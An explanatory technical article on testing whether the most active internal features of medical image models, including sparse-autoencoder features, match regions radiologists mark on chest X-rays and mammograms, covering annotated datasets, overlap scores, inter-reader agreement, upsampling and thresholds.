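# Checking whether a medical image model's most active features match the regions radiologists mark

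## Features, activation maps and what an alignment claim asserts

A medical image model is a neural network that takes in a scan, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram, and computes an output, such as the probability of a disease or a draft report. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, try to find out what those numbers correspond to. Medical images give them an unusual aid, because in some research datasets radiologists have drawn a box or an outline around each abnormality they would report, which they call a *finding*. An alignment check compares the places where an internal number is high with the box or outline, called the *reference region*.

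Suppose a researcher has labelled one such number "enlarged heart". Radiologists call this finding cardiomegaly, and on a frontal chest X-ray they usually identify it by a heart shadow wider than about half the chest. The label is hard to check because everybody has a heart in roughly the same place. A number that rises over any heart, enlarged or not, will also rise inside the box a radiologist draws around an enlarged one, so its activation map will seem to confirm the label.

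### From an image to a grid of activations

A convolutional network runs the same set of pattern detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article, describes the result at each layer as a cube of numbers. Two of its axes are positions in the image, and the third is the *channel*, which identifies the detector that produced the number. A vision transformer, the other common design, produces much the same structure by cutting the image into square patches and computing a list of numbers for each. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives a 14-by-14 grid of 196 positions, or *cells*. Each cell holds an activation vector, typically hundreds to a few thousand numbers long. A channel consists of the same entry from every cell's vector.

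Many channels respond to more than one kind of thing, and these are called *polysemantic*. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a channel in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. These inputs don't share some subtle property, because images generated to excite the channel contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a common shape. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives cellphones and rulers as another example.

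The usual explanation is superposition. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea for a radiology audience. A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. On this hypothesis, a network stores many more concepts than it has channels by representing each concept as a direction across several channels. The concepts rarely interfere because any one image contains only a few of them. A single channel in a chest X-ray model might then activate for a wide heart, a pacemaker and a slightly rotated patient, and a researcher could not tell from its average over the cardiomegaly images which of these had activated it.

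### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first in the hope of pulling such mixtures apart. The image model itself stays as it was. In the standard form, which Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use on individual patches, the encoder, the decoder and the training loss fit on one line:

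$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Here *x* is the activation vector at one cell. The encoder multiplies *x* by a learned matrix, adds learned offsets and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU step). The result is *z*, a list longer than *x* in which most entries are zero; Stevens and colleagues use 24,576 entries. The decoder rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each nonzero entry of *z*. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the entries of *z*.

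With λ at 0.01, a code whose entries add up to 10 and which leaves a squared error of 0.50 costs 0.60. A busier code, with entries adding up to 40 and an error of 0.45, costs 0.85. Training therefore moves towards the first, although it rebuilds the vector slightly less well. (Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the *K* largest entries.)

Each entry of *z* is one SAE feature. A *latent feature* is any single number that a model computes from an image or part of an image, so the term covers both SAE features and the network's own channels.

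An alignment check depends heavily on what *x* was. Abdulaal and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the class token, a single vector that summarises the whole X-ray. Each feature therefore has one activation per image and no location, so it can't be compared with a box drawn by a radiologist. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that most vision SAEs are of this whole-image kind, though they trained theirs on patches. Nakka (2025) also trained on patches, using mammograms, in *Mammo-SAE*.

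The SAE's training loss does not reward features for matching the heart or anything else a radiologist would recognise. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its features carry little anatomical information. They trained SAEs on a biomedical image model and on a copy of it with random, untrained weights, using about 910,000 CT and MRI slices. The best SAE on the random copy explained 91.5% of the variance in its activations, within the range for the trained model (89.0% to 94.1%). But the random copy's features classified anatomy with an area under the ROC curve of at most 0.651, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trained model's own activations reached 0.907.

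Chiaburu and colleagues compared the standard quality measures for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with a score for how well a language model could predict a feature's activation on each patch from a description of the feature. The standard measures did not correlate with that score or with one another.

SAEs also have their own failure modes, and Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) list several in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. In feature splitting, one concept is divided among several features. One feature might follow the left border of a wide heart and another the right, and neither would fill the reference region. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases where a more specialised one does, so a heart feature could be inactive on the largest hearts.

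### Activation maps and saliency maps

An *activation map* is the grid with one feature's activation in each cell, stretched to cover the scan. It shows where the feature's activation is high. The map exists whether or not the rest of the network uses the feature.

A saliency map starts from one output, such as "cardiomegaly, 92%", and marks the parts of the image that most influenced it. It looks much like an activation map because both appear as a coloured overlay on the X-ray. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that the usual saliency map covers only one output class at a time and merges all the channels, so it doesn't show which detector at a given spot contributed. A saliency map that highlights the heart could come from a model that measured the heart's width or from one that detected a pacemaker lead lying across it. Stevens and colleagues add that Grad-CAM, a popular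 saliency method, suggests a hypothesis about the model but offers no natural way to test it by experiment.

Activation maps can also mislead, at least in transformers, because attention layers pass information between all the cells. A feature can therefore be high in one cell because of something in another. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced activations back to the pixels that caused them. One feature, which they labelled "Despair", peaked on a patch of bare floor, but pills spilled elsewhere in the picture caused the activation.

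They then inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Such mismatches were rare in the early layers and reached about 14% in layer 22. They concede that judging by eye is subjective, but they also ran a mechanical test. Starting from a blank image, they put patches back one at a time and tracked how the feature recovered. It recovered faster with patches chosen by tracing back than with patches chosen for having the highest activation.

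Cardiomegaly is prone to this problem. Judging whether a heart is too wide requires comparing it with the chest, so the evidence lies at the ribs as well as at the heart's borders. A transformer could store the result in almost any cell. A feature may therefore be related to the finding even if it overlaps poorly with the box.

### Two meanings of "top-activating"

Papers use "top-activating" for two different rankings. The first ranks features by how active they are on a chosen set of images, such as X-rays with cardiomegaly. The second ranks images or patches by how strongly they activate a chosen feature. Nakka used the first ranking to pick features for each breast finding, then looked separately at the regions that most activated each one.

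A feature can respond to images of a concept even though its strongest examples show something quite different. Stevens and colleagues searched the features of DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, for one that responded to Brazil, and found one that fired on their Brazilian pictures. When they ranked a large general image collection by that feature, the top images were of lamps. The equivalent in a hospital would be a feature that ranks high on cardiomegaly images but whose strongest examples all show some implanted device.

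Researchers usually name a feature based on the images that activate it most. Abdulaal and colleagues had a language model write each feature's description from the radiology reports of its highest-activating X-rays, while Wesp and colleagues had a model use the images and their metadata. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) objects that such descriptions rest on correlation, since they pick up whatever the top images happen to share. Its alternative is to give the model a blank white image, force the feature on, and have the attached language model describe what it "sees".

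A plausible clinical name may be attached to a feature it does not describe at all. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. For each feature, a language model read 50 text samples, some that activated the feature strongly and some that did not, and wrote a description. The researchers then asked a language model to use the description to predict whether the feature would be active on 200 new samples. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The description "Enlargement of cardiac silhouette often with pulmonary vascular changes" scored 0.43, below the chance level of 0.5. Of 16,384 features, 7,500 (46%) scored below chance.

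### Four claims about one feature

"This feature detects an enlarged heart" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does an overlap score bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Association: the feature is more active on images with an enlarged heart | Activations on images with and without the finding | No |
| Location: it is active over the heart | Activation maps and reference regions for the same images | Yes |
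| Specificity: it is active on the enlarged heart, and not on similar tissue nearby or on a heart of normal size | Comparison regions in the same images, and images without the finding | In part |
| Use: the model's output depends on it | An intervention on the feature inside the model | No |

Association requires the least annotation to show, only a yes or no for each image, but it is also the easiest to get by accident. Patients with enlarged hearts (cardiomegaly) more often have a pacemaker or fluid in the lungs. They are also more often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, which itself magnifies the heart shadow. A feature that responds to any of these will be more active on the cardiomegaly images. Klotz and colleagues make the general point that a feature can match an annotation through co-occurrence or background without encoding the thing annotated.

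To check location, the researcher needs to know where the feature was active. Overlap scores measure this by comparing the activation map with the reference region, though their exact formulas vary. A feature that identifies portable X-rays by the lettering in the corner of the film fails this check, but one that responds to pacemaker leads may pass because the leads end inside the heart.

A feature that responds to every heart, whatever its size, can meet both conditions for cardiomegaly, overlap with the reference region and association with the finding. Suppose its activation is 1 in each cell over the heart and 0 elsewhere, and that a normal heart covers 40 of the 196 cells and an enlarged one covers 55. On the cardiomegaly images, the map matches the reference region exactly. The feature is also associated with cardiomegaly, since its average over the grid is 0.28 on those images and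 0.20 on the normal ones because a larger heart covers more cells. Yet the activation at any single cell indicates only that the heart is there, not that it is enlarged. Overlap is called *coarse correlation* when it arises because a feature follows an organ, a usual location or an object that tends to be present.

An overlap score partly tests specificity. It drops if the map spills over the diaphragm or the aorta, which are also pale on an X-ray. It can't show whether the feature also responds to hearts of normal size, because radiologists draw no cardiomegaly box on a normal X-ray and the score leaves those images out. Olah and colleagues noted years ago that people struggle to put into words the difference between detecting something and detecting what correlates with it. Their example was an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

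As a stronger test, Klotz and colleagues built pairs of synthetic images that differ in only one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, and checked whether the features matched to that attribute switched on or off accordingly. Correlation with the attribute and response to the change tended to go together. However, larger dictionaries improved the correlation and tended to worsen the response, which is a good reason not to use one as a substitute for the other. *Concept grounding* means that a feature responds to the finding itself, at the finding's location, and not when the finding is absent.

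An activation map can't show that the model uses a feature, because that depends on what the rest of the network does with it. The standard evidence comes from *ablation*, which means setting the feature to zero inside the model, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring how the output changes. Bouzid and colleagues tried a related intervention on features whose descriptions had scored well, pushing them up or down while MAIRA-2 wrote its reports. Even for the best of these features, only 11.3% of reports changed as intended and in no other way. Across all the features, nothing changed in about 35% of cases.

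Each of the four claims is stronger than the last only if it includes the earlier ones. An ablation alone can succeed on a feature that fails specificity. For example, if zeroing the pacemaker feature lowers the predicted probability of cardiomegaly, the model depends on that feature, but the researcher has found a shortcut.

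## Choosing the annotated images and preparing the reference regions

To test where a feature is active, a researcher needs images on which radiologists have marked the finding. Few public datasets have them. *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020) lists nine earlier collections of chest X-rays, only two of which marked findings on the images. One had 247 images. The other was an early release of the collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with hand-drawn boxes on 983 of its 108,948 images. Most of the large collections had only a list of findings for each image, which software had extracted from the written reports.

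Nguyen and colleagues released 18,000 chest X-rays with boxes, from two hospitals in Hanoi. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues released 20,000 mammograms with boxes from the same hospitals, described in *VinDr-Mammo* (2022). *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) introduced CheXlocalize, a set of outlines for X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. The SIIM-ACR set, which *Chest L-Transformer* describes, has outlines only for pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall.

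| Dataset | Regions | Who drew them | What they left unmarked | Images without a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-Mammo | Boxes | Two radiologists independently; a third settled disagreements | Benign findings | 6,703 of 10,000 breasts |
| VinDr-CXR, training part | Boxes | Three radiologists independently; all three versions are public | Anything outside 22 categories, such as implanted devices | 10,606 of 15,000 |
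| VinDr-CXR, test part | Boxes | Three radiologists, then two senior ones who agreed a final version | As above | About 2,050 of 3,000 |
| CheXlocalize | Outlines | Two radiologists; three others repeated the task for comparison | Anything outside ten categories | Depends on the finding: 500 of 720 have no cardiomegaly |
| SIIM-ACR | Outlines | Six radiologists; 12 more reviewed the outlines and another adjudicated | Everything except pneumothorax | 9,378 of 12,047 have no pneumothorax |

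The last column matters because a researcher also has to check that the feature stays inactive when the finding is absent. In the two VinDr sets, radiologists looked at every image and recorded when they found nothing. In the NIH collection, a missing label may only mean that the report didn't mention the finding or that the software overlooked it. The SIIM-ACR images without a pneumothorax may show any other disease.

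Large datasets can have very few examples of a particular finding. VinDr-Mammo has 1,226 boxes around masses but only 18 around skin retraction, three of them in the test set. The number of boxes also overstates the number of findings, because each breast appears in two views and one mass can have a box in each. The dataset doesn't record which boxes mark the same finding, so confidence intervals should come from resampling patients or exams, not boxes.

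The VinDr-Mammo boxes have no biopsy results, so a match shows that a feature responds to regions radiologists find suspicious, but not that it responds to cancer.

### Images the model trained on

A match between features and boxes is less informative if the model was trained on the same images, and least informative if it was trained to reproduce the boxes. The final score should come from *held-out images*, which nobody used to train the features or to choose which features to test. For an SAE, this means checking the training data of both the SAE and the image model.

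Holding images out of training can leave very few annotated regions. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained their models on NIH images, and the held-out part had 191 boxes on 171 X-rays. For the same models, there were 827 outlines on CheXpert images, which came from another hospital.

A model trained on public chest X-rays may well have trained on VinDr-CXR, since a Kaggle competition used a slightly modified version of it. The test set is less likely to have been used for training, but only the training set includes separate readings by three radiologists. The dataset also has no patient identifiers, so nobody outside the hospitals can check whether any patient has X-rays in both sets.

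### Boxes around thin findings

A box always includes some tissue that isn't part of the finding. An oval that touches all four sides of its box fills 79% of it, so a box is a reasonable stand-in for the outline of an enlarged heart. A box is a poor stand-in for a thin, slanting finding, which fills much less of it.

A pneumothorax that runs diagonally along the edge of the lung might have a box 6 cells wide and 6 high on the 14-by-14 grid, but cover only a staircase of 11 cells. The other 25 cells in the box (69%) would be normal tissue. The usual overlap score is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Two features would score as follows.

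| Where the feature is active | IoU with the box | IoU with the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the 11 cells of the pneumothorax | 11/36 = 0.31 | 11/11 = 1.00 |
| A 7-by-7 block of cells that contains the whole box | 36/49 = 0.73 | 11/49 = 0.22 |

Using the box reverses the ranking, so a researcher who picked features by their overlap with boxes would discard the one that follows the pneumothorax and keep one that responds to that whole corner of the chest.

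Outlines avoid this, although they lose some precision when projected onto the model's grid. Where only boxes exist, a radiologist can outline the finding inside a few dozen of them. The average share of the box that the finding fills, here 0.31, is the highest average IoU a perfect feature could reach. This limit differs between findings, so their raw scores are not directly comparable. A mass feature with an IoU of 0.5 may be worse than a pneumothorax feature with an IoU of 0.3.

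### Findings that nobody marked

If a feature responds correctly to a finding that has no box, the comparison counts the response as an error. VinDr-Mammo has such findings because its radiologists, to save time, drew no boxes around findings they rated 2 on the BI-RADS scale. On this scale, 1 means no finding, 2 means a benign finding, and 3 to 5 mean increasing suspicion of cancer. The radiologists gave an overall rating of 2 to 2,338 of the 10,000 breasts, or about 4,700 images.

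A model can have features for benign findings. *DeepMiner* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) showed experts the internal channels of a mammogram classifier, and one of the resulting labels was "benign vascular calcifications", meaning calcium in the walls of blood vessels. On VinDr-Mammo, such a channel would be active mostly where there are no boxes.

The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a calcification feature is active at 100 places, of which 40 are suspicious calcifications with boxes, 35 are benign calcifications without boxes, and 25 are ordinary tissue. Calcium is present at 75 of these places, but only 40 count as correct when scored against the boxes. The other 35 are errors if the claim is that the feature detects *suspicious* calcifications, but not if the claim is that it detects calcifications in general, so the researcher has to settle the wording of the claim before counting.

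The breast ratings partly solve this problem. Radiologists found nothing in breasts rated 1, and the labelling software stopped them from drawing a box there by mistake, so activations in those breasts can count as errors. In all other breasts, activations outside the boxes are undecided until a radiologist has looked at a sample of them. It helps to mix random patches from the same images into the sample, so that the radiologist doesn't know which patches activated the feature.

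On chest X-rays, the missing annotations most likely to cause trouble are those for implanted devices. VinDr-CXR has no category for them, so a pacemaker feature can only match the box around the heart. CheXlocalize outlines both "support devices" and cardiomegaly, so a researcher who suspects that a heart feature is really a pacemaker feature can compare the feature's activation map with both.

### The score a second radiologist would get

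Radiologists don't draw identical regions, so an IoU of 1 is not a realistic goal. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data* reports an average IoU of 0.92 between pairs of radiologists who each drew a box around the heart and lungs. The borders of that box are about as clear as any on a chest X-ray, and most findings have vaguer ones.

Saporta and colleagues measured a human benchmark for each finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings without seeing the first set, and marked the point they thought most representative of each. The researchers scored both the second group's annotations and the maps from seven saliency methods against the reference, using the average IoU and the *hit rate*, which is the share of findings for which the marked point, or the peak of the map, falls inside the reference outline.

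Grad-CAM, the best of the seven methods, had an average IoU 24.0% lower than the second group's in the published paper (26.6% in the preprint) and a hit rate 29.4% lower. Chapagai and colleagues reported that radiologists had a hit rate of 0.888 on 520 of these findings, so they marked a point outside the reference region about one time in nine.

The benchmark differs greatly between findings. For lung lesions, which are usually small, Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% below the second group's in the preprint. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% above. Consolidation often has no sharp edge, so the two groups of radiologists probably drew rather different outlines, and a broad heatmap over the right area overlapped the reference better than a careful second outline did. This explanation is more likely than Grad-CAM being better than radiologists at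 recognizing consolidation. The human score is therefore a point of comparison and not a strict upper limit.

An IoU of 0.40 for a feature is close to the best possible if a second radiologist scores 0.45 against the same reference regions, but poor if the second radiologist scores 0.85. It makes sense to report both numbers for each finding. Saporta and colleagues found that the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared several times in one image, so an average over all findings depends heavily on which findings are included and how common each one is.

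Two details of their design affect how well the benchmark applies to feature maps. The second group knew which findings each X-ray contained, so their score measures how well radiologists agree on where a finding is. It would probably be lower if they had also had to decide whether the finding was there. The main comparison also left out X-rays on which the model had missed the finding. Those X-rays also have activation maps, and a researcher who includes them needs to recompute the human score on the same images.

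### Scoring against the readers' votes

A consensus region doesn't show how much the radiologists disagreed. Consensus can also remove findings, as may have happened in VinDr-CXR. In the training part, the published counts follow the majority of three radiologists, and 1.01% of the images have interstitial lung disease, a scarring or inflammation of the lung's supporting tissue. In the test part, where two senior radiologists reviewed the first three readings, 7.37% do. Yet the share of images with no finding is nearly the same (70.7% in the training part and 68.4% in the test part). The gap may come from differences between the patients, since those with a recorded age were younger in the test part. But it may also come from the majority vote, which drops any finding that only one of three radiologists reported, whereas a senior reviewer could keep it.

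Since the training part has each radiologist's boxes, a researcher can keep the disagreement. For each cell *i*, let *v* be the fraction of radiologists whose box covers it: 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Let *a* be 1 if the feature is active in the cell and 0 if not. A version of IoU that accepts fractions is

$$\text{soft IoU}=\frac{\sum_i \min(a_i,v_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i,v_i)}$$

With a single radiologist, every *v* is 0 or 1 and the formula gives the ordinary IoU.

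In a hypothetical pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), all three boxes cover the same 8 cells, two boxes cover another 4, and one box covers a further 6. A feature active in the first 12 cells scores 1.00 against the majority region. Against the votes, it scores 0.76, because the numerator is 8 + 4 × 2/3 = 10.67 and the denominator is 12 + 6 × 1/3 = 14. A feature active in all 18 cells would score 0.70 against the votes, and one active only in the 8 cells that everyone marked would score 0.63. Activity in a cell that one radiologist marked lowers the score less than activity in a cell that nobody marked.

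No map of zeros and ones can score above 0.76 on this effusion, because the radiologists disagree. The researcher can find this maximum for every image by adding cells to the map, starting with those that have the most votes, until the score stops rising. To compare the feature with a human, the researcher can score each radiologist's box against the votes of the other two. The feature then has to be scored against the same pairs of radiologists, since votes from two people and votes from three give different scores.

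Vote fractions mix disagreement about a finding's extent with disagreement about whether it is present. A cell gets 2/3 whether the third radiologist drew a smaller box that leaves it out or saw no effusion at all. Reporting how many of the three radiologists marked the finding anywhere, alongside the soft IoU, distinguishes these cases.

Another option is to merge the regions with an algorithm called STAPLE, which estimates how reliable each reader is and weights the readers accordingly. *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* used it on spinal fractures that two experienced radiologists and two trainees had marked on 27 X-rays. Weighting makes sense when the readers differ that much in experience. However, the study's merged region was again a yes or no for each pixel, so it no longer showed where the readers disagreed. Neither method is possible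 for VinDr-Mammo and the test part of VinDr-CXR, because the public files have only the final version of the regions.

### Features that match no outline

Some features respond to real structures that no dataset has annotated. In *DeepMiner*, an early example, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network to classify mammogram patches as normal, benign or malignant. Its last convolutional layer had 2,048 channels, too many to inspect, so they ranked the channels by influence, defined as a channel's highest activation on an image multiplied by its output-layer weight for the given class. They kept the 20 channels that were most often influential for each class.

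A radiologist and a medical physicist then looked at dozens of the most strongly activating patches for each of these 60 channels, with the active area highlighted, and described what they saw. At least one of them could name a medical phenomenon for 45 of the channels. These included "edge of a mass with circumscribed margins", meaning a mass with a sharp border, and spiculation, the spikes that radiate from some cancers, neither of which was in the network's training labels.

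An edge feature scores poorly against an ordinary mass outline even if it works perfectly. For a round mass 20 mm across and a feature active within 2 mm of the border on either side, the IoU is 0.25, because the feature is inactive in the middle of the mass and active slightly outside it. Using a ring that extends 2 mm to either side of the border as the reference region raises the same feature's score to 1.

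This comparison only works with outlined regions, since a box doesn't show a region's border. For mammograms, that makes two older public datasets, DDSM and INbreast, better choices. *DeepMiner* used DDSM. But DDSM consists of scanned film, and INbreast has only 410 images.

Experts who name a channel can supply a category that the dataset lacks, which tells the researcher what region to draw. The researcher still has to compare the channel's activity with that region. The experts in *DeepMiner* saw only each channel's strongest examples, so they could not tell how often it missed a mass with a sharp edge. The count of channels named by "at least one of two" experts also includes channels that the other expert could not name. The survey included no channels from an untrained network, so nobody knows how many of those would also have received a plausible name.

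In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (Wu, Peck and colleagues, 2018), three experts looked at channels from four networks. Some channels had no clear connection with breast cancer, and others mixed masses with calcifications. One channel received a clear name, "pectoralis muscle", but this muscle is part of the normal anatomy in many mammograms.

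Once a feature has a name, a radiologist who has not seen its activation maps should mark the named structure on held-out images. If the researcher instead builds the region as a ring around existing outlines, the researcher has to fix the ring's width in advance. Trying several widths and keeping the best would raise the score of almost any feature that is active near a mass.

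## Turning a feature's activations into an image region

A researcher can compare a feature with a radiologist's outline only if the feature has an activation map. An SAE trained on the vectors of individual grid cells provides this map. If an SAE was trained on a single vector for the whole image, no later processing can recover the feature's location.

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, studied features in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They fed the SAE each patch's vector instead of the pooled vector for the whole image, which let them display each feature as a heat map. They point out that whole-image activations can also link features that belong to different places. For example, a cow feature and a field feature are active on the same photographs because cows stand in fields. In a chest X-ray model, the same could happen with a feature for fluid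 around the lung and a feature for the tube that drains it.

### Radiology SAEs without maps

Four SAEs for radiology images produce no region to compare with a reference region, because they use a single vector for the whole image. Abdulaal and colleagues used the class token. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) used the 512-number vector that MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports, computes for each X-ray. Wesp and colleagues used one vector per CT or MRI slice.

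MAIRA-2 turns each X-ray into a 37-by-37 grid of cells, with one vector per cell (1,369 in total), and passes the vectors to a language model. Bouzid and colleagues trained their SAE on the language model's middle layer but kept only the last of these vectors, because the language model processes them in order and the team wanted to avoid interpreting an incomplete image.

| SAE | Image vectors used | What the researchers tested instead of location |
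|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues | Class token | Reports written from the active features, edited images, and a radiologist's assessment of the reports |
| Renzulli and colleagues | One per X-ray | Correlation with disease labels; automatic naming |
| Wesp and colleagues | One per slice | Reconstruction, image retrieval, whether a feature's top images show the same organs, and automatic naming |
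| Bouzid and colleagues | Last of 1,369 per X-ray | Descriptions based on text; steering of the generated reports |

Some of these tests produce names that include a location. Renzulli and colleagues had MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, name each feature from its top images and then use the name to distinguish images that activate the feature from other images. MedGemma was right more than 70% of the time for 21 differently named SAE features, compared with two of MedCLIP's own features. Its accuracy was 75% for a feature it named "Right-sided pleural effusion with possible loculations". This is evidence that the feature is associated with such effusions, but it doesn't show where in the X-ray the feature responds.

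Wesp and colleagues had organ labels for their scans but used them only to list the organs in each slice. With an SAE trained on patches, the organ outlines behind these labels could serve as reference regions for anatomy, but not for disease, because the dataset excludes pathological cases.

Bouzid and colleagues released their SAE, so a researcher could run it on the other 1,368 vectors to get a map. But the SAE wasn't trained on those vectors, so the researcher would first have to check that it reconstructs them well.

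### The layer and the receptive field

For a model with maps, the researcher first chooses the layer. In a convolutional network, this determines the size of the grid and also how much of the image can affect one cell, which is the cell's *receptive field*. If *r* is the width of the receptive field in pixels and *j* the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells, a layer with filters *k* cells wide that move *s* cells at a time changes them to

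$$r_{\text{new}}=r+(k-1)\,j,\qquad j_{\text{new}}=j\,s$$

A network might have four blocks, each made of two 3-by-3 convolutions and a 2-by-2 pooling step that halves the grid's width and height. The receptive field grows from 1 pixel to 6, 16, 36 and then 76 pixels wide, while the distance between cells grows from 1 pixel to 16. On a 224-pixel image, this gives a 14-by-14 grid. The overlay shows each activation as a 16-pixel square, but the activation depends on a 76-pixel square, which has more than 22 times the area. A feature that responds correctly to the edge of a mass can therefore be active in a cell 30 pixels away.

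Vision transformers have no such limit, because attention connects all their cells. The misplaced activations that Han and colleagues found were more common in late layers, which is a reason to prefer an earlier one. But an early layer may not yet have computed anything as complex as a diagnosis. There is no agreed rule for choosing a layer. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) searches each layer of an image generator separately for the SAE features that represent a named object, and proposes no method for choosing between layers. Researchers can compare several layers on one set of images, as long as they compute the final score on held-out images and report how many layers they tried.

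### Matching the grid to the image

The map has 196 values, while a 1024-by-1024-pixel X-ray has about a million pixels. One way to compare them is to enlarge the map. Nearest-neighbour upsampling gives every pixel the value of its cell, so the map stays blocky. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to display its 16-by-16 maps. Bilinear upsampling blends the values of nearby cells into a smooth overlay, which suggests more detail than the model has.

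The upsampling method can change the score considerably. Suppose only one cell is active and the reference region is exactly that cell. Nearest-neighbour upsampling gives an IoU of 1. With bilinear upsampling, the activation fades out over a square two cells wide, so keeping everything above zero gives a region four times the size of the cell and an IoU of 0.25. Keeping everything above half the peak gives a region that fills only 61% of the cell, so the IoU is 0.61.

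The other way is to shrink the reference region to the map's grid, which avoids interpolation but requires a rule for partly covered cells. Baker counts a cell as inside the region if more than half of its pixels are. Requiring at least half is practically the same rule.

This rule erases small findings. A square lesion inside a single 16-pixel cell has to be at least 11.3 pixels wide to cover half of it. That is 52 pixels in the 1024-pixel original, or about 2 cm if the image spans 43 cm. Lesions up to twice as wide may also disappear if they fall where four cells meet. A feature that responds to an erased lesion then looks worse than one that doesn't, because its correct activation lies in a cell marked as background. Baker's procedure, for example, treats every patch of an image with an empty mask as a negative example.

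To prevent this, the researcher can always mark the cell that the lesion covers most, or keep the covered fraction of each cell and use the soft IoU introduced above for radiologists' votes. In either case, it helps to report how many lesions the half-covered rule would have removed.

### The threshold

The researcher next picks a cutoff and keeps the cells where the feature's activation is above it. Mencattini and colleagues used a cutoff of zero. This works for SAE features, which are exactly zero in most cells, but not for many of a network's own channels, which can be slightly positive almost everywhere. Setting the cutoff at a percentile of each image's activations keeps a fixed share of its cells, such as the top 5%. Computing the percentile over the whole dataset instead gives each feature one cutoff for all images, as in Network Dissection, an early method for labelling channels.

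Suppose a lesion covers four cells and a feature has an activation of about 3 in each of them. It also has weak activations, between 0.2 and 0.5, in 12 other cells. On a normal X-ray, the feature has 12 weak activations and no strong ones.

| Cutoff | Cells kept on the X-ray with the lesion | IoU | Cells kept on the normal X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 16 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 12 |
| Top 5% of each image | 10 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 10 |
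| Top 1% of both images together | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0 |

A percentile cutoff set separately for each image always marks some cells, so it can't show that a feature stays inactive on normal X-rays. A cutoff set over the whole dataset can, but it depends on which images are included. With ten normal X-rays for each one with a lesion, the top 1% would be about 22 cells across those eleven images, and 18 of them would be weak activations. Researchers should therefore set the cutoff using images that won't be scored, and report the mix of normal and abnormal cases among them.

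Sparse features can also break both percentile rules. If a feature is active in three of an image's 196 cells, the 95th percentile for that image is zero. Code that keeps values at or above the cutoff then marks the whole image, while code that keeps only values above it marks the three active cells.

Some SAEs keep only the *K* largest activations at each cell, so even a cutoff at zero depends on the other features. Where a lesion overlaps a rib and a catheter, for example, the lesion feature can drop to zero because *K* other features are stronger.

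### Mask or box

Even when the reference region is a box, drawing a box around the active cells can let a single stray activation sharply lower the IoU. Suppose a feature is active in all nine cells of a 3-by-3 lesion and in one other cell seven columns to its right. As a mask, the ten cells have an IoU of 9/10 = 0.90. The box around them is 10 cells wide and 3 high, so its IoU is 9/30 = 0.30.

Drawing the box only around the connected group of cells that contains the peak solves this problem, but misses the second lesion when an image has two. Using a mask avoids both decisions, but its score against a box is still limited by how much of the box the finding fills, as with the pneumothorax above.

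### Two ceilings on the score

Small lesions have a low maximum IoU however good the feature is. A nodule 20 pixels wide in a 1024-pixel X-ray is only 4.4 pixels wide after the image is resized to 224 pixels. Its box then covers 19 square pixels, while one cell covers 256. Even if the feature is active only in the cell that contains the box, the IoU is 19/256, or about 0.07.

A finer grid raises this ceiling. On a 37-by-37 grid like MAIRA-2's, each cell spans about 28 pixels of the original X-ray. If the same nodule lay inside one cell, it could reach an IoU of 0.52, which no improvement to the feature could achieve on the coarser grid.

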